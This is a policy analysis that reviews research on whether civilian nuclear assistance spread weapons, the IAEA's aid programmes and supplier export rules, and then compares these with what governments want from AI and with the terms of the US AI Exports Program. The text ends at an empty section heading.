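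The "temptation" in the title arises because a government with trained physicists and a working reactor can build a bomb more cheaply than one that starts from nothing. It may not want a bomb in quiet times. But if a neighbour arms or an ally withdraws, it may start a weapons programme in response to a threat that would not have justified building one from scratch.

He followed the article in 2012 with a book, *Atomic Assistance*, that separated the agreements by type. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller writes that agreements about nuclear power were also associated with a higher likelihood of seeking weapons, but he doubts that the power stations themselves were the cause.

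Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, used data on the same agreements to explain why suppliers kept giving nuclear help that may have been dangerous. Suppliers wanted to strengthen their allies, the enemies of their enemies, and fellow democracies. He found very little support for the competing idea that non-proliferation norms guided their choices. A government's strategic value to the supplier did more to earn it nuclear help than its promise not to build weapons, which was its side of the bargain.

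This also complicates his first result. A country that shares an enemy with the supplier has its own reasons to want a bomb, so part of the link between agreements and weapons programmes may come from how suppliers chose their partners.

Four researchers responded to *Spreading Temptation* a year later, in an exchange published as *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). One of them, Matthew Kroenig, had published his own study in early 2009, which points to a much narrower danger.

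### Enrichment, reprocessing and bomb designs

In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) studied only help with the hardest steps towards a weapon, which he called sensitive nuclear assistance. It took three forms: helping to design or build a weapon, supplying a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, and helping to build an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could make such material. He left out scientific exchanges, uranium mining, fuel services and reactors, which made up most of what Atoms for Peace had offered. He counted a transfer only if at least two sources confirmed it.

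By this definition, twelve countries received sensitive assistance between 1945 and 2000. France helped five of them (Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan and Egypt), China and Pakistan helped three each, and the Soviet Union, Italy and West Germany helped one each. The United States is not among the suppliers. India is not counted as a recipient because the Canadian reactor that made its plutonium falls outside the definition.

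Kroenig then followed 156 countries and estimated each one's hazard, its chance of acquiring nuclear weapons in a given year if it had none already. He controlled for income, industry, rivalries, alliances with nuclear powers, political system and trade. Sensitive assistance raised the hazard by 711 per cent, to about eight times that of a similar country without it. Among only the 18 countries that had a weapons programme, the increase was 338 per cent. The second figure is a better estimate of the assistance's effect, because limiting the comparison to these countries removes much of the difference between governments that wanted a bomb and those that did not.

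Both figures rest on very few events. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and only three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive assistance. The result holds if any one of the three is dropped. If two are dropped, the effect is no longer statistically significant, which means that chance could easily account for it. Even with all three included, the standard error for the eightfold estimate implies a 95 per cent range from a little over twice the hazard to about 28 times.

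The histories of individual programs make it easier to believe that nuclear help spread weapons than the statistics alone would. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, gave it a weapon design, trained its scientists and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests. By 1967 Israel had assembled a bomb. When China gave Pakistan enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully working. Iraq tried to enrich uranium on its own between 1981 and 1991 and failed with at least four methods. Working designs and experienced people spared Israel and Pakistan much of that trial and error, and left other governments less time to press them to stop.

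Sensitive assistance did not always lead to nuclear weapons, though. Nine of the twelve recipients had none by 2000, although one of those nine, North Korea, tested its first in 2006. Japan received help with reprocessing from 1971 and has not sought weapons.

Kroenig's most relevant finding for Atoms for Peace, reported in a footnote, is that countries that had ever received foreign help to build a research or power reactor were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons. The association was negative in every version of his model and statistically significant in some. This is hard to reconcile with the view that civilian help is generally dangerous. He suggests that the NPT's bargain may have worked, with countries giving up the option of a bomb in return for reactors. But the same pattern would appear if reactors had mostly gone to countries with no interest in a bomb.

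*Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig's companion article on the suppliers, found that their strategic position best explained who gave sensitive assistance. Countries were more likely to help if they were weak relative to the recipient, shared an enemy with the recipient and had little to fear from superpower pressure. A new nuclear state constrains a great power that might otherwise intervene there, while a weaker supplier has less to lose. This fits the absence of the United States from the list and France's role in the 1950s and 1970s.

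Aid from the IAEA falls between general civilian cooperation and help with bomb material. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the agency's technical cooperation programme in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014). According to Miller's summary, they found that countries were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons if they had received technical aid on the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of steps from uranium mining to the handling of spent fuel. The result is awkward for an agency whose statute requires it to keep its assistance out of military use. But the aid may not be the cause, because a government already planning a bomb has a particular reason to ask for fuel-cycle help.

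### Power reactors

Miller looked at whether a country had a power reactor operating or under construction, rather than at agreements or transfers, because the public argument is usually about whether new nuclear power stations will lead to new nuclear weapons. For the start of a weapons programme, he used dates compiled by the political scientist Christopher Way, who looked for serious steps such as a cabinet-level decision to build weapons, or work on technology with no other use.

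Between 1954, when the first power reactor came into service, and 2009, seventeen countries sought nuclear weapons by this standard. Ten of them had a nuclear energy programme at some point while they were doing so, but the energy programme came first in only five (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan). The other five (France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan) began building power reactors after they had begun seeking weapons, which weakens the case that energy programmes lead countries to seek weapons. Only Argentina had a power reactor running before it sought weapons, and scholars dispute whether it ever wanted a bomb. Another 28 countries had energy programmes and never sought weapons, including Japan, Finland and both German states, which faced serious threats.

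Miller calculated how likely a country was to start a weapons programme in any one year from 1954 to 2000. The country-years and yearly chances in the table below are his. The number of programmes is calculated from them, and the last row assumes a constant yearly chance over three decades.

| | No power reactor | Power reactor operating or under construction |
|---|---|---|
| Country-years | 5,418 | 780 |
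| Weapons programmes started | 11 | 4 |
| Chance per year | 0.20% | 0.51% |
| Chance over 30 years | about 6% | about 14% |

A country with a reactor was about two and a half times as likely to start a weapons programme in a given year as a country without one. The difference was 0.31 percentage points, or about three extra programmes per thousand country-years, and more than 99 per cent of the country-years with a reactor passed without a new programme. Over thirty years, however, the chance adds up to about 14 per cent with a reactor and 6 per cent without, a difference that could reasonably worry a supplier if reactors caused it.

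Miller found little evidence that nuclear energy programmes make countries more likely to seek weapons. Rich industrial countries are more likely to build nuclear power stations and better able to build bombs, so he controlled for income and industrial capacity. With those controls, an energy programme raised the odds of seeking weapons by 40 per cent, a difference well within the range of chance, while industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. He tested three definitions of an energy programme, each with three sets of controls. In seven of the nine results, countries with energy programmes were less likely to seek weapons, but none of the nine was statistically significant.

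He deliberately left nuclear scientists, cooperation agreements and sensitive assistance out of these calculations. An energy programme might lead to a bomb through any of them, so holding them constant could have hidden the effect he was looking for. Leaving them out made the test as favourable as possible to the argument against reactors. The results changed little when he added NPT membership and measures of nuclear capacity as a check.

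The data include only fifteen new weapons programmes, though, so failing to find an effect is weak evidence that none exists. Miller concedes this, but argues that if too little data were the problem, his estimates should be large, positive and imprecise, whereas most are small and negative. That is a reasonable argument against the view that power stations greatly increase the danger, but it doesn't rule out a modest increase.

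### Who asks for help, and which programmes count

A government that already wants a bomb may seek nuclear help for that reason, as South Korea did when it ordered a French reprocessing plant. The help and the weapons programme would then appear together in the data even if the help made no difference.

In Kroenig's data, recipients of sensitive assistance had an enduring rival in 76 per cent of the years recorded, against 27 per cent for other countries, and substantial heavy industry in 75 per cent, against 23 per cent. He matched recipients with the most similar non-recipients he could find, which brought the two groups within three percentage points of each other on both measures. After matching, the estimated effect grew to a hazard almost 13 times as high. But matching can account only for measured traits, and no data set records how badly a government wanted a bomb. A determined government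 would be better at both finding a foreign supplier and finishing the weapon.

Selection can also make help look safer than it was. If suppliers refused power reactors to the countries they trusted least, the record of the countries that got them would understate the risk. Miller considers this possible but finds few attempts to block a reactor. He cites the cases of Libya and Iran, both of which had already started weapons programmes, and only the Libyan reactor was blocked.

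Researchers also have to decide what counts as a programme. Iran began building a power reactor at Bushehr in 1975, stopped during its war with Iraq, and started its weapons programme while the site was idle. In the data, it counts as a country whose energy programme came before its weapons programme. Without Iran, the raw link between reactors and new weapons programmes shrinks by about a quarter on the model's scale and is no longer close to statistical significance.

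The classification of North Korea also affects the comparison of success rates. Among countries that sought weapons, four of the nine with an energy programme got them, as did three of the eight without one. Miller puts North Korea in the second group because it never had a working power station and kept its reactors secret for years. Moving it to the first group changes the success rates to 50 per cent with an energy programme and 29 per cent without, which would support the case against reactors. But keeping Miller's classification of North Korea and using another scholar Philipp Bleek's list of weapons programmes gives countries without energy programmes the higher success rate, 60 per cent to 50.

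Kroenig's study is harder to follow on Egypt. His table lists it as receiving French help with reprocessing from 1980, but his case history says it failed to get a bomb because nobody would give it substantial help. Both may be defensible, since the French contribution could have been small, but a yes-or-no variable counts it the same as everything France did at Dimona.

The same country can count as evidence for either side of the argument, depending on how a researcher defines help. Miller points out that 24 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. They include Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, all of which sought weapons according to Way's dates. A researcher who counts agreements would treat such a country as evidence that civilian cooperation is dangerous, provided it signed before its weapons programme began.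 Miller counts it as a country that sought a bomb without nuclear power. Much of the disagreement between the two studies may come from how they classify cases like these.

Quantitative researchers have reported more than thirty statistically significant predictors of nuclear proliferation, although only about two dozen countries have ever sought nuclear weapons. With so few cases, some of these correlations probably arose by chance.

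### How a power station can restrain its owner

A nuclear power programme makes it technically easier to build a bomb, but Miller suggests that politics offsets this advantage. Power reactors attract inspectors and spies, and they give the country that owns them something to lose.

To test the first idea, he used 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were seeking nuclear weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 15 per cent of the assessments of countries with power reactors built or under way, compared with 52 per cent for other countries. But they overestimated it in 48 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for the others, so a reactor mostly made them more suspicious and hardly more accurate. Suspicion may be enough for prevention. The sample could be skewed, though, because governments release such documents selectively. The United States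 also imposed sanctions more often on weapons-seekers with energy programmes, in 29 per cent of the years they spent seeking weapons, compared with 9 per cent for those without.

Iraq shows how not having a nuclear power programme could help a government hide its work on a bomb. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and judged that its chances of a bomb by the 1990s depended critically on getting a foreign reactor. Iraq was turning to enrichment instead, and it was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the Gulf War ended the effort.

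The second restraint comes from dependence on foreign fuel and equipment. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands, most said Taiwan had to accept them, because nuclear plants would soon generate half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Sweden became similarly dependent without a confrontation. Its government had set up a nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for making weapons, but the reactors needed American heavy water. By 1963 Swedish officials had concluded that reactors running on enriched uranium made more financial sense. That fuel would also come from the United States, on the condition that Sweden accept inspections. Washington kept the price low to encourage this choice.

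Both governments were friendly to the United States, as Miller notes, so they are easy cases for his argument. France, India, Pakistan and South Africa built bombs even though their nuclear energy programmes gave outsiders a means of pressure. The United States threatened no sanctions against France, and it waived those against India and Pakistan when other interests seemed more pressing. South African leaders believed that sanctions would continue because of apartheid whatever they did about the bomb, so the pressure was ineffective.

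Rebecca Davis Gibbons (2019) makes a stronger claim for nuclear assistance in *Supply to Deny*. She examined how governments decided whether to join non-proliferation agreements and found that offers of nuclear technology helped persuade them, above all in the case of the NPT. Indonesia, Japan and Egypt joined the treaty partly to obtain technology from Western suppliers. Members would then face more serious consequences if they later sought weapons. If she is right, a study that counts only the weapons programmes of countries that received help misses part of the benefit, because the offer had already influenced which commitments those countries made.

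In Kroenig's statistical tests, NPT members were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons, which gives Gibbons some support. But governments that did not want a bomb were also the most willing to sign, so the treaty's own effect is uncertain. Case studies like Gibbons's are better suited to separating that effect from what governments already wanted, because they can show what a government considered before it signed.

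### Which help was dangerous

The evidence that nuclear help spread weapons is strongest for help with bomb material and bomb designs. Kroenig's estimate is imprecise, but the physics, the histories of Israel and Pakistan, and the result for IAEA fuel-cycle aid all support the same conclusion. For power reactors, the data could fit either a small increase or a small decrease in risk, and the fear that a power station usually leads to a bomb seems wrong.

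Training and general cooperation remain the hardest to judge. Fuhrmann found them dangerous, which fits the history of Pakistan and South Africa, where people mattered more than shipments. Miller accepts that his own result does not refute this finding. He suggests that cooperation agreements and small aid projects gave recipients knowledge without making them depend much on the supplier, who could punish them only by cancelling an agreement of little value. Cutting off the fuel for a country's power stations was a much heavier penalty. On this view, a large, visible project that needed constant foreign supply was safer than a modest one that left only skills behind. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly.

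All these studies also count a country that stops just short of a bomb as a success. By one count, 21 countries built enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring weapons, and 15 of them had nuclear energy programmes. Miller argues that such countries cannot start a nuclear war and that sanctions and intelligence are a large part of why they stopped. Their neighbours may still have to plan for the possibility that they will build a bomb.

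None of these estimates measures how risky an AI export would be. They all describe events with dates, such as a cabinet decision or a first nuclear test, and a researcher would struggle to name the year in which a country acquired a dangerous AI capability. Kroenig could separate sensitive from ordinary help because scientists broadly agreed that enrichment and reprocessing plants were the dangerous part, but there is no such agreement about chips or models. Converting a relative increase into an actual risk also requires a base rate, and nobody has one for AI. Most importantly, the near-zero result for power reactors reflects the combined effect of the reactors and the inspectors, fuel contracts and sanctions that surrounded them. Similar restraints would have to be built for AI before an exporter could rely on that result.

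## What recipients gained from nuclear aid and what they want from AI

Fuel contracts and the threat of sanctions restrained Sweden and Taiwan because both governments had nuclear programmes they did not want to lose. Most developing countries never got a power station from Atoms for Peace. They received research reactors, training, and materials and methods for hospitals, farms and water authorities. It is harder to put a value on this aid than on a power station, and a country can more easily do without it.

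Much of this help involved radioisotopes, unstable forms of an element that give off radiation, many of which are made in reactors. Doctors use radioisotopes to find and destroy tumours, and plant breeders expose seeds to radiation and keep the useful mutants. In Rorotoko's *The Wretched Atom* (2023), the historian Jacob Darwin Hamblin writes that the United States and other nuclear powers offered the developing world things such as plant breeding, food irradiation and water treatment. He adds that most of the countries wanted electricity.

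### What the IAEA provides

The IAEA delivers such help through its technical cooperation programme, which supplies experts, training and equipment. According to the IAEA, the programme supported 151 countries and territories in 2024, including 36 that the United Nations classes as least developed. It had €135.4 million available that year (IAEA, *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024*, 2025), an average of about €900,000 per country or territory.

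Most of the money comes from a core fund, and the agency suggests a contribution for each member state. In 2024 the target was €96 million and members paid 95 per cent of it. The United States and China together paid 41 per cent of that. Of the 177 members, 111 paid their full share, 16 paid part and 50 paid nothing. The payment record is a poor guide to how much recipients value the programme. Cameroon and the Democratic Republic of the Congo each gave more than five times their suggested amount, which is some evidence that they found the projects useful, but Malawi did not pay its share, which was €1,920.

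Asia and the Pacific had 232 national and 56 regional projects active at the end of 2025, according to *Strengthening of the Agency's technical cooperation activities* (2026), by the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna. The agency proposed 452 projects worldwide for 2026 and 2027, according to a news summary by AllMind. The EU's *Strengthening of the Agency's technical cooperation activities* (2026) lists health and nutrition, food and agriculture, and safety and security as the largest areas of spending in 2025.

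Recipients gave their view at the agency's board meeting in June 2026. G-77 and China (2026), a bloc of developing countries that negotiates jointly at the United Nations, praised the work on cancer, crop pests and groundwater. It also complained that money and staff had not kept up with the number of countries asking for help, that some equipment arrived late or not at all, and that several governments refused visas to trainees and experts. Members had paid 99.6 per cent of the core fund's target for 2025, but total new resources fell.

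The bloc dislikes the programme's growing reliance on donations outside the core fund, because it cannot count on them from one year to the next. These donations grew from 16 per cent of the programme's resources in 2015 to 25 per cent in 2024, according to the IAEA's accounts.

The G-77 and China also insisted that technical cooperation should carry no conditions, and specifically rejected nuclear security as a condition. India's ambassador delivered one of the bloc's two statements, although India has never joined the NPT. The IAEA can suspend help to a state that violates its safeguards, but otherwise these governments regard the programme as something the agency owes them, which makes it difficult to use as leverage. Few governments would change their weapons policy for €900,000 a year anyway.

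### Hamblin's argument that the promise served the suppliers

Hamblin argues in his book, *The Wretched Atom*, that the promise of civilian atomic energy was "a formidable tool of state power" because it exploited the hopes and anxieties of poor countries. According to a review of the book in E-International Relations, American officials in the 1940s wanted uranium and the mineral monazite for their weapons programme, and they urged India, Brazil and Argentina to concentrate on farming and medicine. Those uses required only radioisotopes, which American weapons plants produced as waste. A country that followed this advice would not compete for uranium and would be a customer for surplus American radioisotopes.

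Suppliers promised new foods, cures for diseases and fertile deserts to make nuclear aid attractive. Hamblin calls this vision "cornucopian" and doubts much of the science behind it. Researchers, including some at the US Department of Agriculture, found no significant difference between the effects of X-rays and atomic sources on plant growth, which suggests that breeders could have used X-ray machines instead. In India, scholars disputed whether a celebrated irradiated wheat, Sharbati Sonora, contained more protein than other wheat.

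Critics at the time saw a colonial pattern, with "white" atomic energy for electricity and "colored" for agriculture and medicine. Governments that could find another supplier did so. The Japanese newspaper owner Matsutarō Shōriki had helped the Americans publicise the peaceful atom, but when he realised they did not intend to share power technology, he and the Japanese government bought power plants from Britain in 1957.

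After China's first nuclear test in 1964, the United States became more willing to share power reactors, partly to persuade countries such as India and Iran to give up the option of building a bomb. It later also promoted reactors to oil exporters. Henry Kissinger wanted to create "a flow of benefits" that those countries would not want to lose.

Hamblin's evidence about the suppliers' motives is strong, and it fits the American records from 1955, in which officials talked mostly about winning over the developing world. It is less clear that the United States was withholding something it could have delivered. When Eisenhower made his offer, nobody in the United States had built a civilian nuclear power plant. By 1957 that was no longer a valid excuse in Japan's case, but a poor country with a small electricity grid would have struggled to use a large reactor long after that.

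A benefit can also be valuable even if the giver's motive is selfish. Kissinger's plan could work only if the buyers valued what they were getting. Hamblin (2023) denies that his book is antinuclear, although some supporters of nuclear power assumed it was and sent him hate mail.

### The case that the programmes delivered

Officials who ran or funded these programmes describe the results more favourably in *Sharing The Atom*, a podcast from the National Nuclear Security Administration, the American agency responsible for nuclear non-proliferation. Laura Holgate, then the American ambassador to the IAEA, said the IAEA had helped parts of Africa to control the tsetse fly, which spreads sleeping sickness to people and livestock. Technicians release sterilised male flies, and females that mate with them have no offspring. The fly population shrinks, so farmers can keep cattle in places where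 the disease used to kill them. The cattle then plough and carry water, work that women had often done by hand.

A second project brought together 13 countries, from Mauritania to the Central African Republic, to map groundwater that crosses their borders. Its first phase ran from 2012 to 2017. Local scientists learned to analyse the isotopes in water samples and wrote reports for their own governments.

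The speakers were promoting the programmes, and none compared the results with what the same money could have done through ordinary aid. The case for them is most convincing for cancer, because the IAEA is trying to bring radiotherapy to countries that have no machines. But the speakers' own examples show that the programmes have met little of the need. Kwaku Aning, a Ghanaian diplomat who once ran technical cooperation at the IAEA, said that Ghana had four radiotherapy machines for 30 million people, and that patients from neighbouring countries flew for hours to use them. Marco Marzo, who heads the joint Brazilian-Argentine nuclear inspectorate, estimated that Brazil was meeting only a third of its need for medical isotopes.

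Hamblin and the officials can both be right. The health and farming projects did some good, but they were also a cheap substitute for the electricity that most recipients had asked for. Such projects earn goodwill, but they give the supplier much less influence than a power station that needs new fuel every year or two.

### How suppliers narrowed the promise of Article IV

Article IV of the NPT gave every party a right to peaceful nuclear technology. Developing countries have complained since the 1970s that suppliers took back part of that right through export rules the suppliers wrote among themselves. The UN Secretariat's *Other Activities Relevant to Article III* (1995) describes this sequence of events.

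In 1974 exporters published their first common list of controlled equipment, and buyers outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to accept safeguards on any item listed. Most developing countries tolerated this because they thought it only clarified what the treaty already required. But they objected to the guidelines the Nuclear Suppliers Group issued in 1978, after India's nuclear test. Under these, any plant a buyer built with supplied know-how needed safeguards, and exporters were to take special care over reprocessing and enrichment. In 1992 the group added a list of dual-use goods, which developing countries considered badly defined. In 1994 it told members to approve a sale only if they were satisfied it would not contribute to proliferation, which left the decision to the seller's judgement.

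Recipients said that these rules slowed their development and that they had no part in writing them. They also said that suppliers distinguished too little between countries that had joined the treaty and countries that had refused, so membership brought them fewer benefits than they had expected. Suppliers replied that safeguards gave everyone the confidence to trade, and that common rules stopped exporters from competing by offering laxer terms. France's sales in the early 1970s show that exporters did compete this way. But French diplomats foresaw the resentment. According to the Wilson Center, they did not want other countries to accuse France of helping to "gang up" on them.

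The export rules were probably not the main reason why so few poor countries had nuclear power. Building nuclear plants was becoming much more expensive, and the Chernobyl accident in 1986 raised new doubts about safety, so even many rich countries stopped ordering them. According to the UN Secretariat, by 1985 developing countries' objections to the rules were more about equality among states than about economic harm.

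The political damage was greater. In *Nuclear Collisions*, written with Al-Assad and colleagues, the security scholar Steven Miller (not Nicholas Miller, who studied power reactors) describes two incompatible readings of the treaty. Many Western specialists regard the right to peaceful technology as a design flaw because it covers enrichment and reprocessing. Many countries without nuclear weapons see it as one of the main things they received for giving up the bomb. The 2005 American agreement with India worsened the dispute by giving India most of the commercial benefits of membership without the obligations. Governments that already thought the bargain unfair asked why they should accept further inspections while India was exempt.

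This grievance persists. In its *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), delivered at the NPT review conference on 4 May, the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, protested against "undue restrictions" on nuclear exports, claimed a sovereign right to the full fuel cycle and asked for a larger technical cooperation fund. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026) records that the conference failed to agree on a final document, but Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) names the Middle East and Iran's nuclear programme among the main disputes.

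An AI supplier could repeat this mistake. If it promises broad access and later decides that some of the technology is too dangerous to share, it will have to narrow its offer just when it most needs recipients to accept stricter checks.

### The gap in access to AI

Poor countries lag furthest behind in computing hardware. *The Other AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Lu and Winter-Levy, 2025), cites Oxford University data showing that Africa and Latin America had almost no AI computing hubs in mid-2025. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held 59 per cent of the world's capacity in hyperscale data centres, the very large sites that cloud companies run. Nigeria had more than 19,000 technology start-ups, but no large American cloud company had built a full-scale data centre there. Amazon had opened only a smaller facility in Lagos.

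AI use has spread more widely than the hardware it runs on. Within weeks of its release in early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded mobile app in 140 markets, including Brazil and India. A student with a phone can use a model that runs on another continent, but a hospital or tax office that wants to keep its records in the country needs a data centre there, which requires funding.

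### What governments ask for

Much of the evidence about what governments want from AI comes from American analysts who hope to help American companies win these markets. That goal gives them a good reason to listen to buyers, but they tend to treat buyers' wishes as a sales problem.

Recipients' most obvious concern is price. Lu and Winter-Levy report that Chinese cloud companies in Southeast Asia typically charge 20 to 40 per cent less than American ones. Open-weight models are cheaper still, because a user pays only for the compute to run them. Many governments also want data centres in their own countries, to protect private data and keep some control, but often cannot finance or build them without foreign help.

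Governments also want models that work in local languages and suit local needs. In 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba advertised support for 119 languages and dialects in its Qwen3 models, including Bengali, Burmese and Urdu, while Meta's Llama 4 covered twelve. Lu and Winter-Levy doubt that the models' abilities differed that much, but think that even if Alibaba exaggerated, it showed more interest in those customers than Meta did.

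Recipients want local business as well as skills. *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, warns that countries do not want to be passive consumers. It recommends giving local companies a share of the work, citing Honduras, where the Californian company MeetKai set up a national AI platform through the state telephone company.

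Many governments group these demands under "AI sovereignty", though they disagree about what it means. Honduras spoke of "national ownership" and "data sovereignty" when it launched its platform in November 2025. Britain's AI minister defined sovereignty as having enough "strategic leverage" to ensure access to the technology and its benefits. In February 2026, delegates from more than 100 countries adopted a declaration that defined it as "complete independence" from foreign technology platforms. All three definitions reflect a worry about depending on a foreign supplier. CNAS reports that some governments fear American companies have a "kill switch" that could shut down their services.

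Some countries reduce that risk by dealing with both the United States and China. Indonesia prefers the United States as a security partner, but Chinese companies helped build its telephone networks and undersea cables. Brazil has strengthened its technological ties with China. Lu and Winter-Levy suggest that the United States should help such countries build data centres and in return ask them to remove Chinese networking equipment from sensitive systems. A government that accepted would get the data centres but lose some of the protection of having a second supplier.

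The old complaint about who writes the rules now extends to AI. At the June 2026 meeting of the IAEA board, the G-77 and China asked the agency to consult member states on the criteria for using AI in its own work.

### Where these wishes conflict with a supplier's control

A supplier could meet most of these wishes, but some ways of doing so would leave it little to inspect or withdraw.

| What governments want | What a supplier could offer | What control the supplier would keep |
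|---|---|---|
| Affordable compute | Cheap loans or subsidised cloud access | Strong over cloud access; much weaker once the country owns the chips |
| Models in local languages | A hosted model adapted to the country, or an open-weight model | Strong over a hosted model; almost none over downloaded weights |
| Skills and local business | Training and contracts for local companies | None over what people have learned |
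| Privacy for government data | Confidential computing, which hides data even from the cloud company | Can end the service, but cannot read the data |
| Protection against a cutoff | Open-weight models on locally owned computers | Little beyond repairs, new chips and newer models |

Cheap cloud access and local-language models fit a bargain best because the recipient uses them every day and the supplier can still stop providing them. Lu and Winter-Levy count the supplier's ability to restrict cloud services when necessary as an advantage, but to a buyer it looks like a kill switch.

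Protecting a recipient's privacy can conflict with checking how it uses AI. CNAS recommends confidential computing for sensitive work in health, finance and defence, and by April 2026 at least two American cloud companies offered it in data centres in countries including Brazil, India and South Africa. It would reassure a government that foreigners were not reading its files, but it would also prevent the supplier from seeing whether a defence ministry was using the service in ways it had promised not to. Nuclear inspectors did not face this problem in the same form, because they could weigh plutonium without reading a country's secrets.

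Open-weight models give the recipient the most independence, and CNAS proposes that the United States offer them to countries that insist on it, after testing the models for dangerous capabilities. Trusted buyers would get the most advanced models as a hosted service. Each government could then choose between better performance and more control. The arrangement would also create two classes of access, as the nuclear programme did when industrial countries negotiated for power stations and poorer ones got isotopes. Recipients of open-weight models would still be dependent, because a country that runs downloaded models needs somebody to release the next one. CNAS has since reported that China announced draft export controls that may signal a retreat from open weights.

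Keeping all data at home has its own risks. When Iranian strikes disabled two of Amazon's three data centres in the United Arab Emirates, banks and payment services suffered severe outages. The country's rules on keeping data within its borders had limited the use of backups abroad.

A bargain is still possible with a government that shares the British view of sovereignty. Such a government wants assured access, which a supplier could partly provide by stating in advance what would justify a cutoff. The supplier could also allow a reserve, as the United States did when it agreed to support an Indian stockpile of reactor fuel. A government that wants complete independence would have to refuse any arrangement in which a foreign supplier could punish it by withdrawing service.

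## What the United States and China now offer and ask in return

The United States government began to organise AI exports in July 2025, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025). In it, Trump said that worldwide adoption of American AI would strengthen relationships with allies and secure the country's "continued technological dominance", and he made it policy to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. Eisenhower had similar aims in 1953. But the law that put his offer into effect required a promise from the receiving government, whereas none of Trump's stated aims concerns what a buyer does with the technology.

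The Commerce Department had 90 days to set up an export programme but did not ask companies for proposals until 1 April 2026, more than five months after the deadline. The programme is now called the American SI Exports Program because the administration adopted "Super Intelligence" as its official term for AI that autumn.

### What an export package must contain

*American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), a notice from the International Trade Administration, the Commerce agency that promotes exports, invites companies to apply in groups called consortia. Each consortium must be able to supply all five layers: hardware and cloud services, data systems, models, security, and applications. An American company must lead it, and the American subsidiary of a foreign company does not qualify as the lead. A consortium does not need a buyer to apply. It offers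 a standing package, and American officials put the packages they approve on a menu for foreign governments and companies.

At least 51 per cent of the hardware's value is supposed to come from manufacturing in the United States. Commerce presumes that a package meeting this threshold has enough American content, but one that falls short can still win approval. A strict rule might have defeated the purpose, since a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

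The rules for models are stricter. A consortium can use a model if American owners hold at least 51 per cent of the company that owns it. It can also use a foreign open-weight model if an American company deploys, secures and supports it. Neither option is open to models from "countries of concern", and Commerce will reject any consortium that includes an open-weight model developed in one. Gahntz (2026), in *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe*, takes the phrase to mean mainly China, and notes that the restriction excludes the models of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI.

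Chinese companies cannot be members, subcontractors or local partners. The hardware rules are slightly looser. Applicants must disclose any equipment from a company in a country of concern, which implies a package could contain some.

An exception for "national champions" lets a foreign company be the main supplier of hardware or provide the models, but only in a package for its own country. Gahntz gives the example of the French company Mistral, which could supply the models for a package sold in France while American companies supplied most of the rest. Commerce grants the exception case by case, if it finds that the company's participation serves the American national interest. The exception meets some of many governments' demand for local business, but it is of little use to a country without a large AI company. Local companies in such a country can still get work installing and maintaining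 the systems. Training for local workers, which was central to the 1950s programme, is an optional item in a proposal.

### What the chosen companies receive

Commerce received 78 applications by the 30 June deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Officials said this exceeded their expectations, but former Commerce officials told Politico that the department had expected far more, Gahntz reports.

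On 16 November Commerce named the first 33 consortia. They are led by 19 companies, some of which lead several, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’* (Stan, 2026) describes one package, in which the business-software company Salesforce offers AI agents that run on its own cloud system and use both its own and other companies' models. A "full stack" can therefore resemble a software subscription, and need not include a new data centre in the buyer's country.

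The chosen consortia get help from American diplomats, priority in the review of export licences, and referrals to federal lenders. The International Trade Administration does not guarantee any of the results. A licence can still be refused, and lenders can decline a referral.

Foreign buyers get even less certainty. The privileges belong to the American companies, and the published rules don't address whether supply would continue if a customer's relations with Washington deteriorate. Governments that fear a "kill switch" have asked for assurance that it would.

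A second track opened on 30 November for consortia that form around a particular deal. These consortia need to supply only the layers the buyer wants. This should suit countries that already have some of the stack or want to combine American products with others.

At an AI summit in India in February 2026, American officials also announced new finance tools and a Tech Corps, which is to send volunteers with technical skills abroad through the Peace Corps. The Tech Corps is the closest American counterpart to the reactor school at Argonne, though it is meant to help partners use AI in their own countries, whereas Argonne brought foreign scientists to the United States to study.

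It is unclear how much public money will be available for AI exports. The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports* reports that the Export-Import Bank, which lends to foreign buyers of American goods, has more than $100 billion of unused lending capacity, and that the White House wants to direct it towards AI packages. But *America's AI Exports Program*, a set of recommendations from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says the bank's leaders have signalled that they may use up to all of their remaining $100 billion for energy and critical minerals, which could leave none for AI.

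IFP estimates that the Export-Import Bank and the International Development Finance Corporation, the government's development lender, together have about $305 billion over six years for projects of all kinds, or about $51 billion a year. The largest American cloud companies expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026, so federal lending is too small to change their plans in most countries. It could matter in a poor country where private lenders see too much risk. IFP recommends concentrating the money on contested markets such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia.

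### Which security conditions are public

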